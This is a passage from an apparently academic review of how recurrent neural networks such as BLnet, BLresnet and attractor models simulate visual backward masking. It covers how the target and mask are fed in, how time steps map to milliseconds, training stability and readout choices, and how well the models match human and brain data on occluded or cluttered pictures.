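Spoerer and colleagues chose lateral connections because they are found throughout the brain and had worked well in smaller networks. Leaving out top-down connections also helps in studying masking, because if the network still shows the effect, the effect does not require them. Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues make a similar case for studying lateral recurrence separately in *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, since lateral and top-down recurrence are difficult to tell apart in brain recordings.

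Lateral filters can also learn to inhibit. In an exploratory analysis, Spoerer and colleagues summarised the more than 450,000 lateral connections in BLnet's first layer as a few recurring patterns. The five most important accounted for 43% of the variation. One was plain excitation or inhibition, and another had opposite effects in the centre of a region and its surround. If BLnet shows masking, the cause could therefore be similar to the lateral inhibition that Macknik and Martinez-Conde proposed.

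Testing the more specific claims, such as that feedback carries figure-ground signals to V1 or checks a first guess against the current input, requires top-down connections, which are harder to get working. In *Task-Driven Convolutional Recurrent Models of the Visual System*, Nayebi, Bear and colleagues (2018) used a computer to search through thousands of designs with both kinds of recurrence. More than 80% of the designs picked at random at the start of the search either performed no better than chance or became numerically unstable in training. A few long-range feedback connections improved object recognition, but most made it worse. The search selected designs for accuracy on still photographs, so the surviving connections may not do what feedback in the brain does for a briefly shown target.

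A top-down signal can also combine with the bottom-up signal in different ways. The network in *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) either adds or multiplies them. The choice matters once the target has gone, because an added signal can keep a unit active by itself, but a signal that only multiplies bottom-up input has no effect when that input is zero.

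Tang, Schrimpf and colleagues (2017), in *Recurrent computations for visual pattern completion*, took a third route. They wanted to explain how people recognise objects when only scattered fragments are visible. They kept AlexNet, the feedforward network that Xie and colleagues later compared with brain responses, and connected all 4,096 units of its last layer before the readout to one another. The result is a Hopfield network, in which the weights make certain patterns of activity stable. A state that starts near one of these patterns, called attractors, moves towards it step by step:

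h(t) = clip [ W · h(t−1) ]

Here h is the state of the layer, W contains the connection weights, and "clip" keeps each unit's activity within fixed limits. Tang and colleagues calculated W from the responses to whole objects, with one attractor for each object. The response to a fragmented chair starts some distance from that chair's attractor and should move towards it. None of the weights depend on the fragmented pictures used in the test, so the network cannot have memorized them.

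The attractor layer is easy to build and understand, and Tang and colleagues present it as a proof of principle. But its recurrence begins only after a complete feedforward network has finished, so it has no counterpart to the late signals in V1. A lateral-only network can test the general idea that masks disrupt recurrence, but not whether they disrupt signals returning to V1.

### What stands in for the mask

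The simplest way to simulate a mask is to stop the network early. The modeller treats the network's answer after one or two steps as the masked trial and a later answer as the unmasked trial. A variant changes the number of layers instead of the number of steps. Seijdel and colleagues compared people with feedforward networks of different depths, using a shallow network to represent masked vision and a deep one to represent unmasked vision. Sörensen and colleagues repeated this with networks of 10, 18 and 34 layers, but they warn that networks of different depths may differ in other ways, including how they were trained.

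Stopping the network early also assumes the theory under test. The modeller lets the feedforward sweep finish and then removes the recurrent steps, which is what a mask does according to recurrent processing theory. If accuracy drops, the result shows that the network recognises objects better with more recurrence, but not that a mask interrupts recurrence, because the simulation contains no mask. The result also cannot explain why some masks work better than others, because the simulation represents every mask by the same early stop.

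The alternative is to give the network the target for a few steps and then switch the input to the mask, without resetting the network's state. The mask passes through the same filters as the target, and its activity combines with what remains of the target's. How much of the target survives now depends on the weights and the two images. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* (2014) describes a similar interaction in the brain, where a mask may erase what remains of the target in early areas, so that new bottom-up signals no longer match the top-down signals from later areas. Tang and colleagues used this method with their attractor layer, switching its input to the mask's features after 2 to 256 steps.

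A modeller can also reset the network, setting its state to zero whenever the picture changes. Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks*, used a sequential network, BLnext, that carries its state from picture to picture, and single-image networks that start afresh each time. Starting afresh requires a signal from outside the network that marks exactly when each picture begins. A reset is useful for measuring how hard a picture is to recognise without interference from its neighbours. As a model of masking, it is equivalent to stopping the network early, because the mask can't affect an answer read before the reset, and the reset erases everything about the target.

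Switching the input from target to mask leaves part of the theory's premise untested. In BLnet, a picture passes through all seven layers in a single step, so the target's feedforward sweep is always over before the mask arrives. Giving each layer its own delay doesn't let the mask interrupt the sweep, because the target keeps the head start that VanRullen described and the front of its activity reaches the top layer unaffected by the mask.

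These networks are therefore built so that the mask cannot affect the first feedforward sweep. *A role for recurrent processing in object completion* notes that real masks can disrupt feedforward processing too, at much shorter SOAs than those that affect the recognition of partly hidden objects. To simulate this disruption, a modeller could blend the target and mask within one time step, or make the units respond so slowly that the mask arrives while the first response is still building up.

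### What the network receives on an unmasked trial

In the experiment by Seijdel and colleagues, people saw a target for 34 ms, followed by either five masks of 100 ms each or a blank screen for 500 ms. The target was shown for the same time in both cases, so any difference in accuracy came from what followed it.

Modellers can easily lose this control, because most recurrent networks are built to receive an image at every step. If a masked trial shows the target for two steps and the mask for six, an unmasked trial with eight steps of target removes the mask but also shows the target for four times as long. A fair unmasked trial would show the target for two steps and a blank for six. Sörensen and colleagues kept showing the target in one analysis and removed it in another, where the network kept improving for only one step after the removal.

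A network's response during the blank depends on its kind of recurrence, if any. Nayebi and colleagues point out that a feedforward network with one step per layer stops responding a fixed time after the picture goes off, once the last of the signal has passed through. A network with decaying states responds for longer and then fades. An attractor layer can hold its state indefinitely if it receives no new input. The experiment must include a blank to distinguish these cases.

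The network processes a blank screen like any other image. BLnet's pixel values run from −1 to 1, so a mid-grey screen consists of zeros, but each layer adds constants to its input, so some units will still respond. BLnet also never received a blank in training, because every photograph stayed on to the end. A grey screen might therefore disturb the target's trace in a way that has nothing to do with human vision. Running the same trials with several shades of grey would show how large this problem is.

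### Time steps and milliseconds

Spoerer and colleagues distinguish "engineering" time, used in the earlier equation, from "biological" time. In engineering time, only recurrent connections take a time step, while in biological time every connection does. The choice does not matter for BLnet, because both schemes perform the same calculations, but it does matter for networks with top-down connections. For example, feedback from the fifth layer reaches the first after a single step in engineering time, whereas in biological time the image needs several steps to reach the fifth layer at all.

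Nayebi and colleagues used biological time and fixed each step at 10 ms, the approximate delay between neighbouring visual areas. They argue that the feedforward sweep can't be treated as instantaneous because it takes 70 to 100 ms to reach inferior temporal cortex, while the apparent effects of recurrence unfold over 100 to 200 ms. They set the 10 ms step from anatomy before comparing the network with recordings, so they could not adjust it to improve the match.

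Other conversions between steps and milliseconds are chosen to line the network up with human data. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot directly compare the two units, but to plot their network's masking curve over the human one, they set 0 steps at 25 ms and 256 steps at 150 ms and spaced the rest evenly. This makes a step about half a millisecond. The plot can show that both curves rise, but their agreement along the time axis results from the scaling.

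No single conversion from steps to milliseconds fits the BLnext family of networks. In the 2023 work by Sörensen and colleagues, BLnext best predicted people's answers to pictures shown for 13 ms when it ran for six steps, which would make a step about 2 ms long. With the same filters plus adaptation, which weakens a unit's response according to its own recent activity, the best number was two, which would make a step 6.5 ms long. The conversion also depends on the measure. Two steps with adaptation best predicted which trials people found hard at 13 ms, but the network's overall d-prime was then about 1, closer to people's d-prime at 40 ms.

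Timing is difficult to simulate partly because "time" can mean two things. *Time^2* (Caplette and Gosselin, 2026) separates stimulus time, the moments at which information reaches the eye, from processing time, the moments at which the brain works on it. While a picture stays on, each step of BLnet adds to both, because the network receives the picture again and also processes it further. When a blank follows the target, the target's stimulus time ends but processing continues. Stopping the network early ends both. An SOA of four steps therefore refers to the input, while "the answer after four steps" refers to processing, and the two may not convert to milliseconds at the same rate.

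Caplette and Gosselin revealed random parts of a face at random moments while they recorded people's brain activity. They then calculated how information from each moment affected activity at each later time. In many brain areas, the effects did not simply follow after a constant delay, which shows that the brain processed information differently depending on when in a glance it arrived.

The same analysis would work on a recurrent network, where a modeller can change the input at any step and follow the effect through every later state. It could show whether the target's trace ends when the mask's activity arrives or overlaps with it. Caplette and Gosselin suggest this comparison for two scenes shown in quick succession.

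### Running a network beyond its training

A masking trial can easily need more than eight steps, because it may include a target, a gap, a mask and some time before the response. So can a stream, which contains many pictures. BLnet cannot run for more than eight steps because of batch normalisation.

Networks are easier to train if the activity in each feature map stays within a steady range. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean of a map's values, divides by their standard deviation, then rescales and shifts the result by learned amounts. During training, the network calculates the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of images. It also stores running estimates of both, which it uses after training.

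In a recurrent network, the correct normalization statistics change from step to step. At the first step a layer receives only bottom-up input, and later it also receives its own earlier output. Suppose a map averages 2 at the first step and 5 at the fourth. Subtracting 2 at the fourth step would leave every value 3 too high, and the error would feed into the next step. BLnet avoids this by storing separate statistics for each step, which adds only about 60,000 numbers to the network's 28.9 million. It stores just eight sets, so it has no correct statistics for a ninth step.

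Separate statistics also make normalisation depend on the time step. The statistics for the fifth step come from photographs that have already been shown for four steps. If a mask first appears at the fifth step, the network applies those statistics to it even though it is a new image. Moving the mask to the third step changes both the SOA and the statistics applied to the mask, and either could cause a difference in accuracy.

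BLnext is a repaired version of BLnet. Sörensen and colleagues kept BLnet's filters but used the statistics from the fourth step at every step. They also removed the softmax, a final operation that turns the scores for all categories into probabilities and exaggerates the highest one. With these changes, the network ran for more than 100 steps. They had found by experiment that the fourth step's statistics worked, but BLnet's training did not ensure that they would. In the follow-up, Sörensen and colleagues found that the switch reduces accuracy and that performance on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, declines as BLnext runs longer. When they retrained BLnet with a better procedure and converted it in the same way, it was even less stable.

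They therefore designed BLresnet, which uses one shared set of statistics from the start of training. Its structure comes from residual networks, or ResNets, in which a skip connection adds each block's input to its output, so the block only has to learn what to change. BLresnet splits the calculations inside each block into two halves. The first is feedforward, and the second is a lateral loop that receives the result of the previous step and adds its output to that of the first half. The network has no more parameters than the ResNet it is based on, and it remains accurate well past the eight steps it was trained on.

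The versions differ in how much they can do on the first step. The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that each network named correctly in tests by Sörensen and colleagues.

| Network | Parameters | Correct after step 1 | Correct after step 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLnet | 28.9 million | 57.0% | 62.6% |
| BLnet, retrained | 28.9 million | 59.9% | 69.7% |
| BLresnet18 | 11.7 million | 2.9% | 68.2% |
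| BLresnet34 | 21.8 million | 38.2% | 71.7% |

BLresnet18 reaches a higher final accuracy than the original BLnet with 40% of the parameters, but it classifies almost no images correctly after its first sweep. In Lamme's account the feedforward sweep is enough to assign categories, so BLresnet18 is a poor model of the theory. BLnet fits better because it gets most of its accuracy from the first sweep, and BLresnet34 lies between them. A modeller who picks the network with the best final accuracy may therefore pick one that depends on recurrence far more than the theory implies, and a mask will then appear to do more damage.

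Like normalisation, running a recurrent network for more steps than it was trained on can cause instability. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) trained a recurrent network for six steps to trace a dashed curve through clutter. After six steps, its tracing scored 0.98 for overlap with the true curve, where 1 is perfect. When they ran it for 40 steps on the same picture, the tracing deteriorated badly. A modeller who saw this decline after a mask could wrongly attribute it to the mask. Any masking experiment that runs past the trained number of steps therefore needs a trial in which the target stays on.

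Linsley and colleagues fixed the problem with a penalty during training that pushes the network towards contraction. An update is contractive if it brings any two states closer together when the input is the same. With F for one update and λ for a number below 1:

distance between F(h₁) and F(h₂) ≤ λ · distance between h₁ and h₂

The penalised network also scored 0.98, and its state hardly changed between step 6 and step 40. Linsley and colleagues describe a trade-off between stability and expressivity, the range of things a network can learn to compute. Designs that enforce contraction everywhere tend to perform worse, so their penalty encourages it only near the state where the network settles. Sörensen and colleagues suggest that shared statistics may be another way to get stability without losing too much performance.

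A network that is contractive everywhere will always lose the target eventually, whether it is then shown a blank or any mask. With λ = 0.9, each step of the mask or blank reduces the difference between the network's state after a target and its state after no target to at most 90% of what it was. Less than half of the difference remains after seven steps, and less than a tenth after 22. The informative result is therefore how much faster the target's trace fades with a mask than with a blank.

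### The readout

A recurrent network produces an answer at every step, and the modeller has to turn these into one response. Spoerer and colleagues compared two methods on single photographs. One uses only the answer at the chosen step. The other averages all the answers up to that step. Averaging gave higher accuracy, and it avoided a slight decline at the last steps, so they used it throughout. (They also let the network choose the step itself by stopping once it was confident enough, which serves to model reaction times.)

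In an experiment by Sörensen and colleagues, people looked for a named category, such as flowers, in a stream of six pictures. For each category, the team averaged the network's outputs for ten example pictures to get a prototype. They then correlated the network's output at every step of the stream with the prototype and kept the highest correlation.

Each method makes an assumption about the observer's memory. Using only the last state assumes that observers respond from what is active in visual cortex at that moment. Using the peak assumes that they remember the best evidence they had at any point, and that later images can't disturb that memory. This is reasonable for a stream in which people know what to look for and can notice it as it goes by, but much less so for a masked target that they have to identify afterwards. Averaging falls between the two, since the mask dilutes the earlier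 evidence without deleting it.

A toy example shows how much depends on this choice. Let a single number, e, stand for the evidence about the target. While the target is on, the evidence keeps 80% of its previous value at each step and gains 1:

e(t) = 0.8 · e(t−1) + 1

The evidence reaches 1, 1.8, 2.95 and 4.16 after 1, 2, 4 and 8 steps of target. When the target ends, the evidence stops gaining 1 per step. It still keeps 80% of its value per step during a blank, but only 40% during a mask. The mask or blank follows the target immediately, so the SOA equals the target's duration. The table shows the evidence two steps after the target ends, its average from the first step to that point, and its peak.

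| SOA in steps | Late state, blank | Late state, mask | Average, blank | Average, mask | Peak, blank or mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 0.29 | 1.35 | 0.95 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 1.89 | 0.47 | 2.07 | 1.64 | 2.95 |
| 8 | 2.66 | 0.67 | 2.93 | 2.57 | 4.16 |

The readout alone can determine whether a masking effect appears, even when the network's activity is identical. The mask removes three quarters of the late-state evidence at every SOA. It removes 36% of the average evidence at the shortest SOA and 12% at the longest. It removes none of the peak evidence, because the evidence is always highest just before the target disappears.

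The values in the peak column rise with the SOA only because the target is on for longer. A modeller who ran only masked trials would see performance improve as the mask came later, which would look like a masking curve even though the mask had no effect.

Continued input causes a similar error. If the target stays on for two more steps instead of being replaced by a blank, the evidence at an SOA of 2 grows to 2.95, compared with 0.29 when the target is masked. About two thirds of that difference comes from removing the target, and only the rest comes from the mask.

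The late state gives a type A curve. If the network needs evidence of 0.6 to name the target, it succeeds on all four blank trials but only on the longest masked trial. Some of this improvement is again due to longer exposure, so it is better to show the target for two steps every time and vary only when the mask appears. Six steps after the target's onset, the evidence is then 0.05, 0.09, 0.18 and 0.37 for SOAs of 2, 3, 4 and 5, and 0.74 without a mask. The curve can only rise because each step of delay replaces a step that keeps 40% of the evidence with one that keeps 80%, which doubles what is left.

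This example has no feedback from later areas to earlier ones, and even a single slow cell could decay in this way. A type A curve from a recurrent network is therefore weak evidence that masks work by interrupting feedback. This decay alone couldn't produce a type B curve. The example also doesn't explain why a mask should speed up the decay. The 40% figure is an assumption, whereas in a real network the weights would determine it.

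Nayebi and colleagues built a full-sized network on almost the same principle. In their "Time Decay" model, each layer keeps a learned fraction of its previous state, and there are no learned lateral connections between units. The model recognised objects no better than its feedforward base, and it matched the later responses of cells in monkey V4 and posterior inferior temporal cortex less well than the network with full recurrence. Simple decay therefore explains those recordings poorly. But the recordings did not compare masked with unmasked targets, and a network like this could still produce a type A curve. Running it through the same masked and blank trials as BLnext or BLresnet would show how much of their masking decay alone can explain.

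## Simulating a single target and mask

Masks impair recognition of some pictures much more than others. People can usually name a clear, isolated object even when a mask follows closely, but they often fail if the object is faint, partly hidden or set against a busy background. The usual explanation is that the feedforward sweep is enough to recognize a clear picture, while a poor one also needs recurrent processing, which the mask interrupts. Most of the simulations below test whether a network shows the same difference. This is a more demanding test than looking for an overall drop in accuracy, because almost any network that carries its state over from one image to the next will do worse when a mask follows the target.

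### Top-down feedback and degraded pictures

Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly (2012), in *The Limits of Feedforward Vision*, tested this explanation on people and on a network with top-down recurrence. Their analysis covered 16 students, who saw pictures of cannons, cars, fish, guns, keys and trumpets and chose among the six names. Each picture was shown for 100 ms. On masked trials, a jumble of patches cut from the object pictures replaced it for another 100 ms, while on unmasked trials the list of names appeared immediately.

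The team hid parts of the objects by fading soft-edged circles of the picture into the grey background, with 29 circles in the control condition and 73 in the heavily occluded one. A low-contrast condition also had 29 circles, but with contrast cut to a quarter. The mask lowered accuracy in all three conditions, and it did so more for heavily occluded objects (p = 0.03) and low-contrast objects (p < 0.001) than for the control pictures.

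The network has one layer for V1, one for V2 and V4 together, one for inferior temporal cortex and one for the categories. Feedback from the layer above generally supplies 10 to 20% of a layer's input. All connections are excitatory, and a separate rule keeps only the most active units in each layer on, usually 10 to 20% of the layer's units. Wyatte and colleagues present the network as a model of feedback, but this rule also makes units within a layer compete.

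For a masked trial, the modellers gave the network a picture for some number of processing cycles and then switched to a mask without resetting the activity. The network's answer was the category unit that was most active at cycle 50. They varied only the mask's onset to fit the human data, and cycle 25 fitted best. The network then showed the same interaction as people, and masks had effects of a similar size. Its overall accuracy on low-contrast pictures was lower than people's, and a contrast of 40% would have fitted better than the 25% that people saw.

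The modellers also measured, at each cycle, how closely a layer's response to an occluded object resembled its response to the same object without occlusion. With 20% of the object hidden, the inferior temporal layer quickly reached the right pattern, and a mask at cycle 20 came too late to disrupt it. With 50% hidden, the early responses were weak. Activity in the inferior temporal layer had to move gradually towards a stored pattern, strengthening the layer below through feedback and receiving a stronger signal in return. This feedback process began shortly after cycle 20, so a mask at cycle 20 stopped it.

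The network's answer therefore survives if the layers settle into a stable state before the mask arrives. They take longer to settle for degraded pictures, so the mask is more likely to disrupt the answer. The interaction held when the mask arrived anywhere from cycle 20 to cycle 35. If 25 cycles correspond to the 100 ms in the experiment, each cycle lasts 4 ms and this range is 80 to 140 ms, which excludes the much shorter SOAs that most masking experiments use.

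However, the simulation doesn't compare masked and unmasked trials fairly. People saw the target for 100 ms with or without a mask, but the network received it for 25 cycles on masked trials and for all 50 on unmasked trials. Losing the target early should itself hurt recognition of degraded pictures most, because the network takes longest to settle on them. The shorter input could therefore produce at least part of the interaction without any interference from the mask.

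Wyatte and colleagues also switched off the feedback by setting its weights to zero. The layers' activity then levelled off soon after their first responses, and heavily occluded objects could fail to activate the right category. This shows that feedback repairs the response to occluded objects in this network. But they report this test only for unmasked pictures, so it doesn't show how much a mask would impair the network without feedback.

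The repair also differs from the figure-ground signalling that masks abolished in monkey V1. *Recurrent Processing during Object Recognition* (2013), which uses a similar procedure to hide parts of objects, explains that the circles have soft edges to avoid introducing many new edges, because the model has no mechanism for deciding whether an edge belongs to the target or to something in front of it. The network can fill in a weak pattern, but it cannot do the kind of perceptual organisation that Lamme thinks requires recurrence.

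The simulation helps to choose between theories of what feedback contributes. In predictive coding, feedback carries a prediction of the incoming signal, and each area passes on only the error. Wyatte and colleagues argue that a degraded picture, which differs a lot from anything in memory, should then produce large errors and strong responses. But in the recordings they review, responses to occluded and low-contrast objects are weaker and get stronger with time, which fits feedback that amplifies a weak signal. This argument doesn't depend on masking, since a mask could interrupt either process.

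### Settling into an attractor

Tang and colleagues used a larger set of pictures and varied the SOA. They took 325 pictures of animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles, and made 40 versions of each that showed only randomly placed fragments, for a total of 13,000. Twenty-one people saw pictures for 25 to 150 ms, followed by 500 ms of either a grey screen or a visual noise mask. The mask always followed immediately, so the SOA equalled the duration of the target. Because unmasked pictures had the same range of durations, the researchers could separate the effect of the mask from the effect of a short exposure.

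Without a mask, people named the category correctly 80% of the time when 35% of the object was visible and 59% when only 10% was. Guessing would give 20%. Longer exposures helped only slightly. With a mask, accuracy on partial objects fell sharply at SOAs up to 100 ms, and it fell more at shorter SOAs. Accuracy on whole objects fell only at the shortest SOAs. Masks also impaired recognition when a black surface hid part of the object, and when people had to classify unfamiliar shapes they had never seen partly hidden.

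AlexNet turned each picture into a pattern of activity, and the attractor layer then moved this pattern towards the ones it had stored for whole objects. At step 0, the patterns for fragmented chairs, faces and fruits were close together and far from those for whole objects. By step 16, the patterns for fragmented chairs largely overlapped with those for whole chairs. Once the layer had settled, it identified 57% of partial objects correctly, significantly better than AlexNet alone. The objects it got right also became more similar to the ones people got right, although people remained much better at faces.

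To simulate the mask, the team ran the noise picture through AlexNet and fed the resulting features to the attractor layer after a chosen number of steps. Accuracy rose as the mask came later, which gives a type A curve. It was 37% with a mask at step 2 and 58% with a mask at step 256, about the same as without a mask.

How the target and mask combine matters a great deal, but the main article gives no formula for it. It only describes the final activity as "combining the partial object and the mask". The published equation for the layer has no term for new input, since the target sets the starting state and the connections determine how it changes. The mask can't have just replaced this state, because that would have erased the target and left accuracy at chance for every SOA.

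The timing of the mask can change which object the network settles on, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the modeller adds the mask's pattern to the current state, and the network then moves to whichever stored object the sum resembles most. A fragmented chair starts with a similarity of 0.3 to the stored chair and 0.2 to a stored face, and the mask has a similarity of 0.1 to the chair and 0.3 to the face. If the mask arrives at once, the totals are 0.4 for the chair and 0.5 for the face, so the network settles on the face. If the mask arrives after the state has reached a similarity of 0.9 to the chair and 0.1 to the face, the totals are 1.0 and 0.4, so the network settles on the chair.

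With the mask counted five times, the late totals become 1.4 and 1.6, and even a settled network gets the answer wrong. With the mask counted only a quarter as much, the early totals are 0.325 and 0.275, and the mask does no harm. Settling explains why an early mask should hurt more than a late one. But the size of the drop, from 58% to 37%, also depends on how strongly the modeller chose to feed in the mask, so its resemblance to the human drop is weak evidence for the model.

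On unmasked trials, this network has an advantage over the one that Wyatte and colleagues used. The target only sets the starting state, so the layer continues to settle without further input. By the published equation, an unmasked picture would therefore yield 57% however briefly it appeared. Longer exposure likewise hardly helped people when no mask followed. However, the network is unrealistic in that the layer's memory of the picture never fades.

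In humans, masks impair recognition of partial objects but have little effect on whole ones. Tang and colleagues describe masking in their network only for partial objects, so the simulation doesn't cover the second half of this finding. The network would probably show the same pattern, because its response to a whole object starts at or near an attractor and has little further to move.

### Which pictures suffer most

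If masks interrupt a slow process of completion, pictures that take the brain longer to complete should be easier to mask. Tang and colleagues tested this picture by picture. They had earlier recorded from electrodes inside the brains of people with epilepsy as they viewed partial objects for 150 ms without a mask. They chose two electrodes that responded selectively to object categories and used the time of the peak response to each picture as its latency. Then they showed 650 of the same pictures to 33 other people, with masks at various SOAs.

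For each picture they calculated a masking index:

masking index = 1 − (area under the picture's masking curve)

The area is scaled to equal 1 if everyone recognises the picture at every SOA. The index is then 0 for a picture that the mask never affects, and 0.8 for one that people recognise no more often than the 20% expected from guessing. One partial picture produced a peak response at 206 ms and had an index of 0.03. Another picture of the same object produced a peak at 248 ms and had an index of 0.20.

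Among pictures from each electrode's preferred category, those with longer latencies tended to have a higher masking index (r = 0.37, p = 0.004). The correlation is modest, with latency accounting for about 14% of the variance in masking. But a close match was unlikely because the latencies came from single trials and the patients were not the people who did the masking task. There was no significant correlation for pictures outside the preferred category.

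The index uses only masked trials, so a picture that is hard to recognise under any conditions also gets a high score. Tang and colleagues corrected for difficulty statistically, and the correlation remained. An index based on the difference between each picture's masked and unmasked accuracy would control for difficulty more directly.

The further a partial picture's features in AlexNet lay from the average for whole objects of its category, the later the brain responded to the picture (r = 0.30 for the last layer before the readout). Pictures that the feedforward network represents badly therefore tend to take the brain longer to process, even after correction for their masking index. The natural next step would be to calculate a masking index for every picture in the attractor network and compare it with the human one. Adjusting the strength of the mask would be much less likely to make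 the network match humans on which pictures are most affected by masking than on average accuracy.

*Brain-inspired Recurrent Neural Algorithms for Advanced Object Recognition* (Schrimpf, 2017) describes the same modelling work and adds experiments on context, with one result that fits less well with the idea that masks remove whatever recurrence contributes. People recognised difficult objects better within their surroundings than in isolation, and Schrimpf modelled this benefit with recurrent connections that combine information about the scene and the object. If the brain uses context in this way, masks should disrupt recognition most where context helps, but they disrupted it equally with and without context.

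### Occluded objects in magnetic recordings

Rajaei and colleagues, in *Beyond core object recognition*, looked for the same interaction in brain activity using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the weak magnetic fields that active brain cells produce. Fifteen people saw a camel, a deer, a car or a motorcycle for 34 ms, with black circles covering none, 60% or 80% of it. On half of the trials, a 17 ms blank and then a 102 ms sequence of textures followed, so the SOA was 51 ms. They tested how well a classifier could identify the object from the MEG signal.

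Without a mask, the classifier could identify unoccluded objects from 79 ms after the target's onset and did best at 139 ms. For objects with 60% occlusion, these times were 123 and 199 ms. The mask had no significant effect on decoding when the object was fully visible. With 60% occlusion, the mask lowered decoding performance between 185 and 237 ms, and decoding never rose reliably above chance. With 80% occlusion, decoding failed even without a mask. In a separate test, 16 people named the objects, and masks lowered their accuracy only when circles covered part of the object.

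Rajaei and colleagues conclude that the mask disrupts recurrent processing, probably within areas, and that a purely feedforward account cannot explain why the mask does not affect unoccluded objects. The timing of the recordings suggests that a feedforward account might explain this. If the mask's signals took as long to appear as those of an unoccluded object, they arrived at about 130 ms. By then, decoding of an unoccluded object had nearly reached its peak, while information about an occluded one had only just appeared. A mask that disrupted any processing still under way at 130 ms, recurrent or not, would therefore affect the occluded object more. Recurrence is still a good candidate explanation for why information about the occluded object appeared later.

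Kang, Midler and colleagues (2026) are similarly cautious in *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. They think delays and masking effects strongly suggest "some form of temporally extended processing" but do not prove that it is recurrent. Their networks had to name two overlapping pieces of clothing. The recurrent networks used the identity of the piece in front to determine which features of the piece behind were missing or altered. The feedforward networks did not, though a very deep one was clearly more accurate than most of the recurrent ones.

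This use of the occluder differs from the pattern completion in the networks of Wyatte and colleagues and Tang and colleagues. Their main experiments deleted parts of the object and left no visible occluder to explain the gaps. Tang and colleagues found that people did better when they could see the surface hiding the object. Rajaei and colleagues note that partial deletion delays brain responses by about 100 ms, compared with about 60 ms for occlusion in their own study. A mask may therefore interrupt different operations in the two cases, even if it produces the same interaction.

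Rajaei and colleagues also built a recurrent network, but they did not describe showing it a mask. They started from a feedforward ResNet with 152 layers and treated most of those layers as repeated passes through five recurrent stages. The network needed 13 passes to match human performance at 60% occlusion and 43 at 80%. Its representations, unlike AlexNet's, resembled the MEG signals recorded while people viewed occluded objects.

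The team then compared the network's errors with those of people who had and had not seen a mask. Like other uses of early stopping, this comparison supports the claim that occluded objects need more processing, and the number of extra passes roughly measures how much more. However, it doesn't show that a mask interrupts that processing.

### Objects on busy backgrounds

Seijdel and colleagues (2021) left the objects intact and varied the backgrounds. Sörensen and colleagues describe the experiment and used its data for their own simulations. Sixty people had to decide whether a target was a bird, a cat, a fire hydrant, a frisbee or a suitcase. The experimenters cut each object out of a photograph and pasted it onto plain grey or onto a texture of low, medium or high complexity. They made the textures by scrambling photographs until nothing in them was recognisable, so the background could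 make the object harder to pick out but could not reveal what it was.

People did equally well on all four backgrounds when a blank screen followed the 34 ms target. Masks made them do worse on all four, and the more complex the background, the worse they did. Seijdel and colleagues concluded from EEG recordings in the same study that the mask had selectively disrupted recurrent processing of objects on complex backgrounds.

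The four experiments agree that masks do most harm to difficult pictures, but they disagree about easy ones.

| Experiment | SOA | Easiest pictures | Did the mask lower accuracy on them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyatte and colleagues | 100 ms | Lightly occluded, full contrast | Yes |
| Tang and colleagues | 25 to 150 ms | Whole objects | Only at the shortest SOAs |
| Rajaei and colleagues | 51 ms | Unoccluded objects | No significant effect |
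| Seijdel and colleagues | 34 ms | Objects on plain grey | Yes |

SOA alone doesn't explain the differences, because the latest mask in the table did some harm and an earlier one did no detectable harm. The masks and tasks also varied, and a small loss is hard to detect when people get nearly everything right. Xie and colleagues tested more participants than the MEG study did and found that a mask at about 34 ms affected both recognition and brain activity, even for ordinary photographs without occlusion. The claim that the feedforward sweep is enough for easy pictures is therefore too strong. A network that showed no masking on easy pictures would fit only some of the human data.

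The network of Wyatte and colleagues suggests that the ceiling on easy pictures is a real property of the recognition process. The network has nearly finished recognizing a clear object before the mask arrives, so the mask has little effect. A sufficiently early mask should therefore impair recognition of any picture. The results for whole objects at the shortest SOAs and for plain backgrounds at 34 ms fit this prediction.

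### Which networks show the interaction

Sörensen and colleagues repeated Seijdel's comparison of shallow and deep feedforward networks, training ResNets on ordinary photographs of the five categories and then testing them on the pasted objects. A 10-layer ResNet did worse as the background became more complex, like people who had seen a mask, while a 34-layer ResNet was much less sensitive to the background, like people who had not seen one.

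They then asked whether a single recurrent network would move from the first pattern to the second as it ran. They tested four networks with only lateral recurrence: BLnet, a BLnet they had retrained, BLresnet18 and BLresnet34. Each network received an unmasked picture and produced an output at every step. They treated early outputs as masked trials and late outputs as unmasked ones.

All four networks improved with time, but only BLresnet34 improved most on the complex backgrounds. It was sensitive to the background at first but did about equally well on all of them by the end. BLresnet18 improved by similar amounts on every background and still showed slight differences between them at the last step. The original BLnet still did worse on complex backgrounds at the end. Unlike people, the retrained BLnet did best on the most complex backgrounds.

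Lateral recurrence is therefore not enough to produce the interaction. Sörensen and colleagues suggest that the first step must be good enough to recognise objects in simple scenes, so that later steps can deal with harder ones, and that the other networks fail because their first step is not good enough. This explanation fits BLresnet18, which gets almost nothing right on ImageNet after one step. It is less convincing for the two BLnets, which are much more accurate than BLresnet34 after one step. Their first step may still be worse at this task, but good performance on ordinary photographs evidently doesn't guarantee the interaction.

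The result also depends heavily on a single network. BLresnet34 and BLresnet18 share the same design and training and differ mainly in depth, yet only BLresnet34 behaves like people. Retraining each network's output layer ten times showed that the result doesn't depend on that layer's random starting weights, but it didn't test whether another BLresnet34, trained from scratch, would behave the same way.

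### Masking BLresnet34 directly

Stopping the network early leaves out the mask, so Sörensen and colleagues also showed BLresnet34 a target for two or eight steps, with or without a mask afterward. They used 120 pictures and tracked the network's score for the correct category over time.

After a two-step target, the score kept rising for one more step before falling if there was no mask, but fell immediately if there was one. After an eight-step target, it fell immediately either way, but faster with a mask. The mask thus disrupted the brief target more than the long one, as it does in people. The score also rose faster initially for objects on plain grey backgrounds than for those on complex ones.

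In this simulation, unlike the one by Wyatte and colleagues, the target disappears at the same moment on masked and unmasked trials, so the additional drop after the mask must come from the mask itself. BLresnet34 has no top-down connections, so a mask can interfere with recognition without interrupting feedback between layers. Because masking occurs both in the network with feedback and in the one without it, an effect of this kind cannot reveal which connections the mask disrupts in the brain.

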